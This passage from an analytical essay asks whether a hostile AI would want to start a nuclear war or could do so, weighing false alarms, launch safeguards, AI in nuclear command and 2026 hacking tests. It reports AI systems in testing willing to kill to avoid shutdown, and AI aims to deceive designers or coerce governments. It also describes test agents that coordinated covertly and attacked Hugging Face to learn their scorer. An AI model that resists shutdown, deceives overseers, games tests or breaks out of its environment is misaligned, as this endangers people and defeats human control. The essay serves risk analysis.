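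The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, was more worried. It testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions." The GAO and the senators disagree less than it seems, because starting a bomber's engines is premature but reversible, and nobody in 1980 did anything that could not be undone. But even a reversible alert could be dangerous if the other side saw it. Journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see the American alert on their own warning systems and respond, setting off a chain reaction. An unnamed official could only answer that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones. Safeguards inside one country don't protect against two countries alarming each other, and neither the Senate report's conclusion nor Brown's assurance addresses that risk.

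The record of near misses can't settle the dispute alone, because both sides predict a long list of alarms and no war. They disagree about whether the safeguards fail independently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a false alarm has to get past three people, and that in quiet times each has a 5% chance of believing it. All three will believe it once in 8,000 alarms. Now suppose that in a crisis, when everyone expects an attack, each person's chance rises to 30%. All three will then believe it about once in 37 alarms. Even if only one alarm in twenty happens during a crisis, those alarms will account for more than nine-tenths of the danger, and we could learn almost nothing about that danger from an excellent record in quiet times.

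This favours Sagan on the point that matters most. The American alarms of 1979 and 1980, which are the best documented, all happened outside an acute crisis. The B-59 incident happened during one, and the person who misread the situation had a nuclear weapon on board. Petrov's alarm came in a very tense period and its outcome is reassuring, but it is only one case, and the alarm itself was unconvincing.

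Governments have probably hidden other close calls, which makes the record harder to interpret. Aghlani expects they have, in *Too Close for Comfort*, an article about the report he co-wrote. But the cases that become public tend to grow more dramatic in the retelling, as Petrov's alarm and the Norwegian rocket did.

### Multiplying alarms by mistakes

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) tried to use this history to estimate the probability of one kind of accident, in which American or Russian leaders mistake a false alarm for an attack and fire. The method combines a fault tree with a Poisson process. A fault tree breaks an accident into the separate failures that must occur for it to happen, and assigns each a probability. A Poisson process describes events that arrive at random but at a steady average rate, such as calls to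 a fire station.

Put simply, the yearly rate of inadvertent war is the yearly rate of serious false alarms multiplied by the chance that leaders believe one and launch. With one serious alarm every two years and a 1-in-500 chance that each one leads to a launch, the risk is 0.1% a year (these numbers are invented too). If the chance is 1 in 50, the risk is 1% a year. The model also includes the probability of a US-Russian crisis, since leaders are more likely to believe an alarm during one.

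The rate of alarms is uncertain, partly because people count different things. The 147 American conferences in 18 months average about 98 a year, while only two or three alarms a year reached the senior officers. Sources also disagree about which alarms reached that level. According to a White House memorandum of 6 June 1980, the second chip alarm did not, but GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) counts it among those that did. In a supplement to their article, Barrett and colleagues note that there is little public data on how often such conferences took place in the United States, the Soviet Union or Russia.

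The weakest input is the chance that a leader would launch after a false alarm. Measuring it would require observing many leaders as they decided whether to fire on a false warning. As of 1980 no American president had joined a conference about one, and Yeltsin's case is a single observation whose seriousness is disputed. Researchers therefore have to rely on judgment, and because the final risk estimate is proportional to this number, a tenfold error in it produces a tenfold error in the estimate.

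A long list of false alarms is not, by itself, evidence of a high risk of inadvertent war. The warning systems in the model had been in service for about 37 years when the article appeared, without such a war. A steady risk of 8% a year would have had roughly a 5% chance of producing that record, so risks much above 8% are hard to believe, but a yearly risk of one in a million would fit the record too. If historians discovered ten times as many alarms as anyone knew of, none of which led to war, the highest believable chance of a launch per alarm would fall tenfold and the limit on the yearly risk would stay the same. The useful evidence is how far each alarm got and how many of the things that stopped it could have failed.

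The model is more useful for comparing policies, because the doubtful input affects both sides of a comparison. In the model, inadvertent war would become less likely if it were easier to tell a real submarine attack from a false alarm, or if both countries lowered their alert level part of the time. In its summary, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute adds that somebody should study the effect on intentional war before recommending either change. Forces on lower alert might be a more tempting target.

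### Error against deliberate escalation

The existing risk is hard to divide into a share for error and a share for deliberate use. Bennett, in a chapter on studying nuclear risk through historical cases, lists twelve in which leaders used nuclear weapons, seriously contemplated it or might have considered it, and thirteen close calls with an accidental or unauthorised detonation. These totals don't show each kind's share of the risk, because the cases differ in how likely they were to lead to nuclear war. A bomb that exploded in a plane crash would endanger a region, but it would lead to war only if somebody mistook the explosion for an attack. A leader who seriously contemplates a nuclear strike may be one decision away from it. The only nuclear attacks in history, on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, were deliberate.

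Error and deliberate choice can also combine. *Escalation through Entanglement*, an article on the vulnerability of command systems, points out that nuclear and conventional forces often share satellites and communications. During a conventional war, one side might attack these systems for ordinary military reasons, and the other might read the attack as preparation for a nuclear strike. Any nuclear launch that followed would result from a mistake, but in a war that somebody had chosen to fight. Barrett's *False Alarms, True Dangers*, a later paper for RAND, counts as inadvertent any conflict that begins when a country misreads an event as a sign of nuclear attack or as a provocation. By that definition, error contributes to a large proportion of the ways a nuclear war could start. If error means only false alarms that occur without a preceding crisis, its contribution is probably small,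 since people have caught every known case, usually within minutes.

Errors are most dangerous during a crisis, when people already expect an attack and have little time to look for evidence against it. Such errors may account for a substantial part of the existing risk, though nobody has the data to say whether that is a tenth or a half. But they depend on governments first bringing each other to the edge of war, which they mostly do on purpose. A sceptic who thinks the existing risk is very high therefore has to argue that such crises are frequent or that leaders in them are likely to fire, and the list of false alarms doesn't establish either claim.

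## Would a hostile AI want a nuclear war?

Faulty chips, frightened officers or reckless leaders could start a nuclear war without a hostile AI. A hostile AI adds to the risk only if it has a reason to start a war, or if its presence changes what people do with their weapons. Hostility alone isn't such a reason, because an AI could work against people's interests for years and still have good reason to avoid a nuclear war that would ruin its own plans.

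### An attack on its own power supply

AI Impacts, a research group, argues that both sides can lose a conflict, and that killing all humans would be suicide for an AI that still depended on them. The AI's computers need electricity from a grid that people run and repair. Its specialised chips last about five to seven years. Replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, with only a few key companies at each step, and much of the necessary knowledge exists only in engineers' heads. AI Impacts was replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for arguing that advanced AI will kill everyone, who had written that losing a conflict with a powerful enough AI would look at least as deadly as everybody on Earth falling over dead within the same second.

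Attacking people with nuclear weapons would be especially likely to damage such an AI's own interests, because it could destroy power stations that a plague would leave intact, though AI Impacts isn't writing about nuclear weapons in particular. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that the two leading countries in AI, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, and that a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, where many people fear the two could fight. The places an AI would most need are therefore among those a nuclear war would be most likely to hit.

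Nuclear weapons could also damage the computers an AI runs on, though the power supply may be more vulnerable than the chips. A warhead that explodes in space causes an electromagnetic pulse, which induces high voltages in wires and antennas on the ground. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, writes in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) that the pulse can reach 50,000 volts per metre. That would induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna, which could destroy small components connected to it. But a building with metal siding and no windows weakens the field tenfold, and Vermeer thinks large computing facilities may be especially well shielded. A slower part of the pulse could do catastrophic damage to the transmission grid. So a data centre might well keep its chips but lose its electricity, and the AI would need people to repair the power lines.

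AI Impacts thinks the AI might learn to do all this work itself, but that it would have to practise first or gamble its future on untested skills, and that people would notice an AI making semiconductors much more easily than one lying about its aims. In a comment under the post, a reader objects that it never tries to solve the problem from the AI's side, and so misses obvious partial solutions. I think this is fair, because the AI would need only good prospects of having a chip factory before its chips wear out, not a working one on the day everyone dies, and fuel stocks would last much longer with nobody else using electricity. The objection is stronger for a plague than for a nuclear war, though, since fuel stocks and idle power stations are useful only if they survive.

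People who expect an AI to become dangerous usually argue that power, resources and survival help with almost any aim. Rendall and colleagues trace this argument to Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, among other works. But an AI that reasoned this way while it still depended on people would have a strong interest in peace between the nuclear powers.

### When the cost is worth paying

All of this applies only to an AI that needs to keep existing. An AI whose only aim was to kill as many people as possible might have no use for a power grid afterwards. Using nuclear weapons would also take much less work than using a new pathogen, because the warheads already exist, while the AI would have to design, produce and spread the pathogen.

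An AI might acquire such an aim from training that went badly wrong or from an instruction. If a terrorist tells an AI to cause mass death and it merely obeys, the danger is part of the existing risk. The AI becomes hostile in its own right if it carries on after the terrorist wants it to stop.

Rendall and colleagues worry most about an AI that harms people as a by-product of pursuing something else. They quote Stephen Hawking, who compared such an AI to an engineer who doesn't hate ants but floods an anthill to build a hydroelectric plant. An AI that wants the land and electricity people are using has little to gain from a war that ruins both.

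An AI that wants everyone dead also has a reason to care about its own survival. Vermeer's Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* lists four things an AI would need to cause human extinction: the objective, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its plans, and the ability to carry on without human support. The last matters because some people would survive the initial disaster, and the AI would have to go after them. Vermeer and his colleagues at RAND concluded that even a war with every existing warhead would probably leave survivors. An AI could therefore accept being destroyed in a nuclear war only if it would settle for mass death short of extinction.

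An AI with a longer-term aim has a reason to want a nuclear war only if it would be more likely to achieve that aim with the war than by its best other route. This table uses invented numbers to show how the answer can change.

| The AI's situation | Chance of success by the best other route | Chance of success after a nuclear war | Does it want the war? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on people, who suspect nothing | 30% | 1% | No |
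| Depends on people, who are about to shut it down | 0.5% | 1% | Yes |
| Can run without people, who could still defeat it | 40% | 60% | Yes |
| Can run without people, who can't stop it | 95% | 80% | No |

An imminent shutdown matters because it would take away the future that the AI was protecting. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers at Anthropic found in testing that AI systems were willing to kill to survive. This is evidence that a threat of shutdown can produce extreme behaviour, but it falls far short of showing that an AI would choose nuclear war. A war would be a strange defence against an operator about to shut the AI down, because it would have to start quickly enough to distract him and still leave the AI with power.

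Copying itself would usually work better for an AI than starting a nuclear war. According to Vox, current models already run across several data centres, and an AI trying to avoid shutdown would quickly spread to any servers it had access to. If copying itself raised its chance of success from 0.5% to 20%, war would again be a bad bet. The harder case is an AI that has already spread and faces a government prepared to knock out whole networks or power grids to get rid of it.

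The dependence argument also would not apply to an AI that no longer needed people. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra describes "self-sufficient AI", meaning systems so integrated with factories, mines, chip plants and robots that they need no human labour, physical or mental, to keep growing. If a plague killed everyone, these systems could maintain themselves and keep their power plants running.

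Yudkowsky expects a powerful AI to want something like this. According to a transcript of a follow-up interview for the podcast Bankless, he compared such an AI to a civilisation of a billion copies of the mathematician John von Neumann, thinking at 10,000 times human speed. He said it would find plenty of people willing to help it but wouldn't be content to work through them, because humans are "glacially slow".

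An AI that could survive without people would still need the mines, factories and power plants that a nuclear war would destroy. A very capable AI would probably also have less wasteful ways to defeat us. An AI may be most likely to want a nuclear war at an intermediate stage, when it could rebuild from what was left but couldn't yet be confident of winning by other means. Nobody knows how long that stage would last, or whether an AI would pass through it at all.

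### Threats and divided enemies

An AI could also find nuclear weapons useful without wanting anyone to fire them. Rendall and colleagues suggest that a superintelligent AI might seek leverage by hacking critical systems or stealing sensitive information. If it gained some control over nuclear weapons, or convinced officials that it had, it might demand not to be shut down.

If an AI that depended on people threatened to start a nuclear war, it would be threatening its own electricity supply, so officials might reasonably doubt that it would go through with it. They would have more reason to believe an AI that was facing shutdown anyway, since it would have less to lose. Even then, the threat would reveal a hostile AI to governments that might not have known it existed, and give them a strong reason to destroy it. Threatening to black out a city would probably be a better choice, because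 the AI could carry out the threat, restore the power and threaten again. It could not wage a nuclear war on a small scale and then reverse it.

A hostile AI might also turn governments against each other to keep them from joining forces against it. Lukas Gloor, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, imagines an AI sending copies of its source code, with detailed engineering instructions, to foreign governments that have little to lose, and promising to help them achieve world domination. The AI would gain protectors, whose rivals would have a new reason to fear them.

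A hostile AI could also attack one government in a way that implicated another. The exercise in RAND's *Infinite Potential* suggests why that might help the AI. Participants played an American president's senior national security advisers and had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying the attacker emerged as a key need, because it would shape how the United States dealt with other countries. Until officials knew who was responsible, they could waste time on the wrong enemy or retaliate against it.

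An AI using this strategy would want its enemies to be suspicious of each other but not at war, at least while it needed their data centres. However, it might not be able to prevent a war. False alarms are most dangerous when nuclear powers are hostile to each other, so by keeping them hostile the AI could cause a nuclear war it didn't intend.

### Nuclear weapons aimed at the AI

People might also fire nuclear weapons to stop a hostile AI. Vermeer's 2025 paper examines this option, along with shutting down the internet and releasing specialised AI programs to hunt the hostile AI or compete with it for computing power. He considers only extreme emergencies, in which an AI has spread around the world, or is about to, and poses an imminent and catastrophic threat to people and to the survival of the American government. A big advantage of using the electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions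 in space would then be that the United States could produce it quickly over a wide area without asking anyone.

Vermeer finds that four assumptions would all have to hold for the plan to make sense:

- The pulse would have to do enough damage to the electronics or power supplies that the AI needs. Nobody can be sure that it would without setting one off.
- The United States would need enough suitable warheads and missiles. To produce a strong field on the ground, the explosions generally have to happen less than 100 kilometres up, and each one covers only about 100,000 square kilometres at more than three-quarters of peak strength. Vermeer estimates that 50 to 100 explosions would cover the contiguous United States, and about 150 would cover a tenth of the world's land. They would also have to be spaced out, because the atmosphere needs time to recover between pulses.
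- The attack would have to hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to fight back. If the AI had shielded robots or backup copies, people might wreck their own power and communications and leave it in a stronger position.
- Other nuclear powers would have to hold their fire. Without advance communication and a believable explanation, Vermeer writes, the operation "would look exactly like a preemptive nuclear strike" on the countries underneath.

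He thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all four would hold, especially for a global attack, and concludes that nuclear explosions "may not be a viable technical option". If officials could locate the AI, cutting the power to a group of data centres would probably be better. Vermeer told Vox that "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" for dealing with such an AI.

His conclusion is reassuring only if leaders in an emergency would reach it too. The alternatives he studied are also poor. Nine of the twelve organisations that run the internet's root directory of names have their headquarters in the United States, so the US government might be able to shut much of that directory down. But a capable AI could use numerical addresses instead, and even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. A president with no good options who believed the country was about to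 be destroyed might try a very bad one.

A malevolent AI could raise the risk of nuclear war without wanting one. Even if it depended on the power grid as much as people do and was harming them in some entirely different way, its existence could still lead a government to launch a large number of nuclear missiles. Other governments might then retaliate, believing they were under attack.

An AI that foresaw this would have a reason to disarm its opponents. According to SuperSummary's guide to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares argue that humanity could be an obstacle to a superintelligence partly because people can launch nuclear weapons and partly because they could build a rival AI. On this view, nuclear weapons are mainly a threat to the AI, and it would prefer that nobody used them.

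Disabling nuclear arsenals would be difficult. Writing for Lawfare in 2025, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib said it was possible but "far from obvious" that very advanced AI could neutralise them. The United States divides its weapons among land-based missiles, bombers and submarines, and keeps their locations secret. The weapons are not networked, so nobody can hack them directly, and missiles can work with 1950s technology.

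A failed attempt to disable nuclear arsenals could be more dangerous than no attempt. If a government found that part of its arsenal had been disabled, it would probably first suspect a rival preparing to attack, and it would have to decide what to do with the weapons that still worked. A cautious AI might see this and leave the arsenals alone. But Rendall and colleagues describe a situation that makes caution harder, in which people's only chance to stop the AI may come before it reaches superintelligence, and the AI may know that. Each side could then have a reason to strike first, even if both would prefer to cooperate. Even if the AI struck first without nuclear weapons, people might use them in response.

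### Peace without good intentions

The dependence argument partly supports the sceptic. If the first hostile AI still needs human workers and a working grid, it would probably lose more than it gained from a nuclear war, which lowers the added risk. But this dependence gives the AI a reason to avoid only the kinds of harm that would also damage it. It could still steal, sabotage or take control of a government while keeping the grid running. AI Impacts considers an AI that enslaves or persuades the people whose skills it needs until it has learned to do without them. It thinks this would be hard, because the AI would need so many people to cooperate, but an AI that managed it would be extremely dangerous without having any interest in nuclear war.

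The protection may also be temporary. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would find people a hindrance in building a power plant or designing an experiment. Their example is chess, where a person working with a computer plays better than a person alone but worse than the computer alone. The example suggests that the AI would want to stop depending on people. It doesn't show that the dependence will end soon, because chess is a weak guide to running a chip factory, which takes physical skills that nobody has written down.

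An AI's good behaviour in the meantime would be little evidence that its aims were harmless. Rendall and colleagues, citing the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, write that an AI whose aims conflict with ours has an incentive to deceive its designers. While it depended on people, such an AI could help governments prevent wars and keep the power stations running, just as an AI with no hostile aims would.

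## Could a hostile AI launch nuclear weapons itself?

The most direct way for a hostile AI to start a nuclear war would be to launch the weapons without any leader's order. It would have to get past safeguards that governments built to stop spies, mutinous officers and accidents.

### From the network to the warhead

Governments keep the networks that carry launch orders separate from the internet, so an AI running in a commercial data centre could not simply connect to them. This separation, called an air gap, is rarely perfect, because every network needs repairs and new software, which come from outside.

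An intruder inside such a network would still need the right codes, because American launch crews check every order against codes they hold. Many American warheads also have locks called permissive action links, which prevent the weapon from arming until someone enters a separate code.

A launch also requires people to act by hand. Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or with the equipment that launches it. Firing an American land-based missile takes two officers acting together in one launch centre and, normally, two more in another. An AI that controlled every screen in both centres would still need those four people to cooperate.

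The United States vets people with nuclear weapons duties through a Personnel Reliability Program. In a short paper in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace acknowledges that such programmes have had lapses. He argues that they will have to expand as AI spreads into nuclear command, partly because some people's behaviour has changed after dealing with AI systems. A hostile AI that needed people to act for it would have reason to seek out those who can be influenced in this way.

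No one has ever launched a nuclear weapon without authority, but this record is weaker evidence about a determined intruder than about accidents. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that three safeguards each fail independently once in a thousand times. An accident would get through all three once in a billion times. An intruder could spend years looking for one weakness that defeats several safeguards at once. The steps that people take by hand are probably the hardest for software to get around.

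Safeguards differ between countries, partly because anything that blocks an unauthorised launch might also block one that the government wants. Britain has no coded locks on its submarine missiles and relies on the crews to prevent unauthorised launches, so that the submarines could still retaliate if an attack destroyed the government. China stores most of its warheads away from its missiles, so an AI that took complete control of China's launch computers would mostly be able to fire only unarmed missiles. A hostile AI would need to defeat only the weakest country's safeguards, and Russia, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea publish much less about theirs than the United States does.

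### RAND's extinction study

RAND has studied whether AI could use nuclear weapons to cause human extinction, which is a different question from whether it could start a nuclear war. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Vermeer explained in Scientific American that the team examined nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try.

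The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, a news article that quotes the study at length, lists the three routes to nuclear use that the team considered:

- A government could deliberately put AI into the chain of people who decide on a launch.
- An AI could deceive those people, either with propaganda or with false technical data.
- An AI could take control without permission, most likely through computer networks and at some future time when safeguards were weak.

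The team "could find no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction". This conclusion depends heavily on "extinction" meaning that everyone dies. In his article, Vermeer expects some people to survive even if an AI launched every warhead, because people are too widely scattered for the explosions to reach them all, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's usable farmland.

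That argument assumes the AI already controls every warhead, so it can't show that the safeguards on those warheads would hold. The study didn't test whether an AI could start a nuclear war, so it doesn't support sceptics who cite it as evidence that one couldn't.

Starting a nuclear war would also require much less of an AI than causing extinction. An AI that only wanted a nuclear war would not have to hunt down survivors, so it would not need the ability to keep operating without human support, which is one of Vermeer's four requirements. It might also be enough for the AI either to control the weapons or to persuade a president to use them.

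Nuclear weapons could still contribute to extinction if combined with another threat. The Sociable quotes the RAND team as suggesting that an engineered pathogen might not have to kill more than 99% of people if somebody also launched nuclear weapons at the surviving population centres.

*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), a rebuttal from the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on threats to human survival, objects that an advanced AI would have no reason to limit itself to the three methods RAND chose, and that people are bad at predicting what something much cleverer than them would do. Its main argument is that an AI wouldn't have to kill everyone at once. When Germany bombed Rotterdam in 1940, about 1,150 people died and the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered. If an AI could take control by killing a similar share of the world's people,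 about 0.01%, it could then cause extinction by any means and as slowly as it liked.

A reader commented on the post that losing control to an AI doesn't make it easier to wipe out humanity with nuclear weapons, and that the Observatory was unfairly changing the question, since RAND had deliberately chosen a narrow one. He asked for a concrete example of a strategy that would work. The Observatory's side answered that whoever controls a population can order one part of it to kill another, as many genocides have shown.

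The reader is right about RAND's nuclear finding, which the Rotterdam example doesn't affect. But the Observatory is right that extinction is the wrong test of how dangerous an AI with access to nuclear weapons would be. The Rotterdam example suggests that an AI might get what it wanted with a few warheads rather than thousands, if people believed it could fire more. The rebuttal also points out that RAND's full report treats deception and unauthorised control as serious risks, though it doesn't expect either to kill everyone.

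### AI inside nuclear command and control

A hostile AI would face fewer obstacles to launching nuclear weapons if a government had already installed it in systems close to them. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech by Daryl Kimball published by the Arms Control Association, quotes the head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, as saying in March 2026 that AI is "now integral" to the command's mission. The commander was talking about using AI to analyse large streams of data, not to launch missiles.

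In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), Isabelle Williams writes that AI is already entering parts of the nuclear enterprise, where it supports intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decisions. She worries that governments have only a limited understanding of the risks, that the companies building advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations, and that many of the people who run nuclear forces don't understand advanced AI.

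In February 2026 the Federation of American Scientists brought together more than 60 people from government, industry and research to discuss the subject. Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT who used to work for the American Joint Staff, wrote a paper for them that divides nuclear command and control into five functions and judges how risky AI would be in each.

| Function | What AI might do | Long's view of the risk |
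|---|---|---|
| Situation monitoring | Combine satellite, radar and intelligence data | A modest false-alarm risk compared with today's semi-automated system |
| Decision-making | Look up information, later recommend actions | Grows with each step, extreme if AI decides alone |
| Planning | Sort satellite images, plan bomber routes | Fairly low |
| Force management | Predict repairs, update software and cryptographic keys | Modest or negligible |
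| Force direction | Keep communications working, reassign missiles during a war | Lower for communications, high for reassigning missiles |

Long's ranking is sensible for an AI that makes mistakes. If a maintenance program forgets to order a spare part, somebody will notice before it matters. The ranking might be different for a hostile AI, which could exploit the access a job gave it even if the job itself seemed unimportant. Updating cryptographic keys is routine administrative work, for example, but the system for checking orders depends on those keys staying secret. A task that is among the safest to give an unreliable AI could therefore be among the most dangerous to give a hostile one.

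The participants did agree that some uses were unacceptable, such as any that compromised existing fail-safes. The Federation's policy options include "firebreaks", which would prevent a tool introduced for a support task from being used for a more sensitive one without new testing and permission. These would help against an AI whose role grew gradually, but not against one that was dangerous in its original role.

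### Pledges of human control

Governments have mostly excluded AI from one step, the decision to launch. In section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025, the United States Congress set a policy that the use of AI should not weaken the existing principle requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision on nuclear weapons. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

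The July 2026 edition of the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists the positions of seven nuclear-armed states. The Trump administration renewed the US commitment in May 2026, promising to keep a human in the loop "in all cases". Britain and France have made similar commitments. Russia says that human judgment plays a decisive role, but it opposes including terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements because they have no clear legal definition. China wants people to take ultimate responsibility, and India says that nuclear decisions will stay under human control. Pakistan supports the principle and urges the other states to endorse it. The fact sheet has no entry for Israel or North Korea.

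Under a definition the US Defense Department adopted in 2012, a human is "in the loop" if a weapon needs a person to select its targets and authorise the attack. A human is "on the loop" if the machine can act without permission but a person can stop it. These definitions don't specify what a president needs to understand before his approval counts as control. According to the Arms Control Association, the nuclear powers have no agreed limits on AI in nuclear operations and aren't discussing how to enforce the principle of keeping a human in the loop.

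Such a rule offers limited protection against a hostile AI. It discourages governments from connecting an AI directly to launch systems, so the AI would have to make that connection itself. But the rule does not stop an AI from breaking into a system that no government meant it to access, and it still allows AI in every earlier step that shapes the human's decision.

### Would a leader hand over the decision?

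The defence analyst P. W. Singer argues in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026) that no leader would ever delegate the decision to launch nuclear weapons to AI. However, he thinks AI makes people more likely to start a nuclear war themselves.

Some of Singer's reasons are technical. A machine trusted with nuclear decisions would have to be very hard for an enemy to trick, which engineers have found difficult, and it would have no record of past nuclear wars to learn from. He puts more weight on politics. Leaders are confident in their own judgment, and he can't imagine one letting an AI choose a Supreme Court justice, let alone decide whether to use nuclear weapons. An elected leader who proposed it would face a public outcry. An authoritarian leader would be even less willing to share power, and in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission,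 currently Xi, can authorize a launch.

He also argues that armed forces have little use for AI in this role. They want it for finding and hitting moving targets repeatedly during a long campaign, while nuclear weapons are mostly for large targets that planners chose in advance. A study of more than 9,000 published AI-related procurement requests from China's army found none for nuclear decision-making.

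The procurement study is good evidence about the Chinese army's ordinary priorities but weaker evidence about nuclear command, because an army that wanted AI for nuclear command would have good reason not to advertise for it. Singer overstates the legal barriers. He says they prohibit fully autonomous nuclear decisions, but section 1638 states a policy about what AI "should not" do, and Biden and Xi affirmed a principle without signing a treaty. Singer accepts that governments could change or ignore such rules, so his argument relies on leaders' unwillingness to give up power.

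The Soviet Union tested that unwillingness with Perimeter (Perimetr in Long's paper), a system meant to guarantee retaliation if an attack killed the country's leaders. Once someone had activated it and certain conditions held, it would make a nuclear launch possible without further action by the leadership. The United States dealt with the same fear by giving some authority to commanders and setting a clear line of succession. Long explains that the Soviet Union did neither because it had no clear succession and little trust between civilians and officers. Accounts published since the Cold War generally describe a small crew in a bunker who still had to send the final order, so Perimeter was only partly automatic.

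Perimeter seriously weakens Singer's claim about authoritarian leaders. He assumes that a leader who hates sharing power will refuse to share it with a machine. But such a leader may also refuse to name a successor or trust his generals, and then a machine might look like the safest way to threaten revenge. Long imagines such a leader commissioning an AI copy of his own nuclear decision-making, although nobody knows whether a faithful copy is possible. North Korea's 2022 law on its nuclear forces orders an automatic and immediate strike if an enemy attack endangers the forces' command system. "Automatic" could mean only that officers have standing orders, but the motive is the same as the Soviet Union's for Perimeter.

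Still, Perimeter was meant to retaliate after the country's leaders had been killed. It isn't evidence that a living leader would let a machine decide whether to start a war, and Singer is probably right that almost none would. The realistic danger is a standby system for retaliation that uses AI where Perimeter used fixed rules. A hostile AI in such a system would need to make it look as if the conditions for a launch had been met, and the government would already have removed many of the other barriers to a launch.

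Even if leaders never delegated any control to AI, a hostile AI might still gain it by hacking. Singer's argument is only about what leaders will choose to do, so it doesn't rule this out.

### Breaking into computers in 2026

Tests suggest that AI's hacking skills have improved quickly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in April 2026 that no model could complete its expert-level hacking exercises before April 2025, but that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of them a year later.

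Those exercises test separate skills, while a real attack may need dozens of steps in the right order. AISI therefore built simulated networks called cyber ranges. One, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a company's network. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes another, "Cooling Tower", as an attack on an industrial control system, which is somewhat closer to military equipment. AISI reported that by May 2026 a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. No model had completed "Cooling Tower" before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts.

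These tests leave out much of what makes a military network hard to attack. The attacks start just after the intruder has gained access, and gaining access may be the hardest part of attacking a launch network. AISI acknowledges that the ranges also lack active defenders, defensive software and any penalty for setting off an alert. And the testers explicitly told Mythos Preview to attack, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*, so its results are evidence of its skill but little evidence of its aims.

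OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, appears to be more capable. It is the first model OpenAI has rated "Critical" for hacking, the top level on the company's scale for dangerous abilities. OpenAI explained in August that a model qualifies if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes Astra as having the first of these abilities "with the right tools and access".

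Irregular, a company that tests models for dangerous abilities, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra real software and hardware to attack, with no planted weaknesses. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra succeeded in 63% of the easy tasks, compared with 14% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On medium tasks, Astra succeeded only 30% of the time, up from 15% for Sol. The products it attacked were current ones that anybody can buy. A nuclear launch system is secret and few copies exist, so an AI would have much less chance to study it or practise on it.

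AI systems have also broken into a real organisation without anyone asking them to. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a hacking test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had shared more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the incident as one of the company's reasons for strengthening how it monitors and contains its models.

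This incident matters more to the argument than another high test score would. It shows that AI systems can attack outside organisations without being told to, and that a supposedly isolated environment can still have a way out. As far as anyone knows, the agents had no wish to harm humanity, but they did something serious that their operators had not authorised, and they cooperated on a large scale.

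### From Hugging Face to a launch network

Unlike a launch network, Hugging Face has customers who connect to it over the internet. An AI that can break into thousands of internet-connected companies may still be unable to reach a computer with no connection, and none of the 2026 tests measured whether it could.

Official findings give some reason to doubt that isolation is enough. In 2010 William Lynn, then the American deputy defense secretary, disclosed that a foreign intelligence agency's malicious software had spread through classified military networks in 2008. In *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), the GAO reported that testers had found serious weaknesses in nearly all the American weapon systems under development between 2012 and 2017. Neither case involved a nuclear launch, and the GAO didn't identify the weapons. But they show that the American military has sometimes been much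 less protected than it believed against human intruders, who had far less time and patience than an AI might have.

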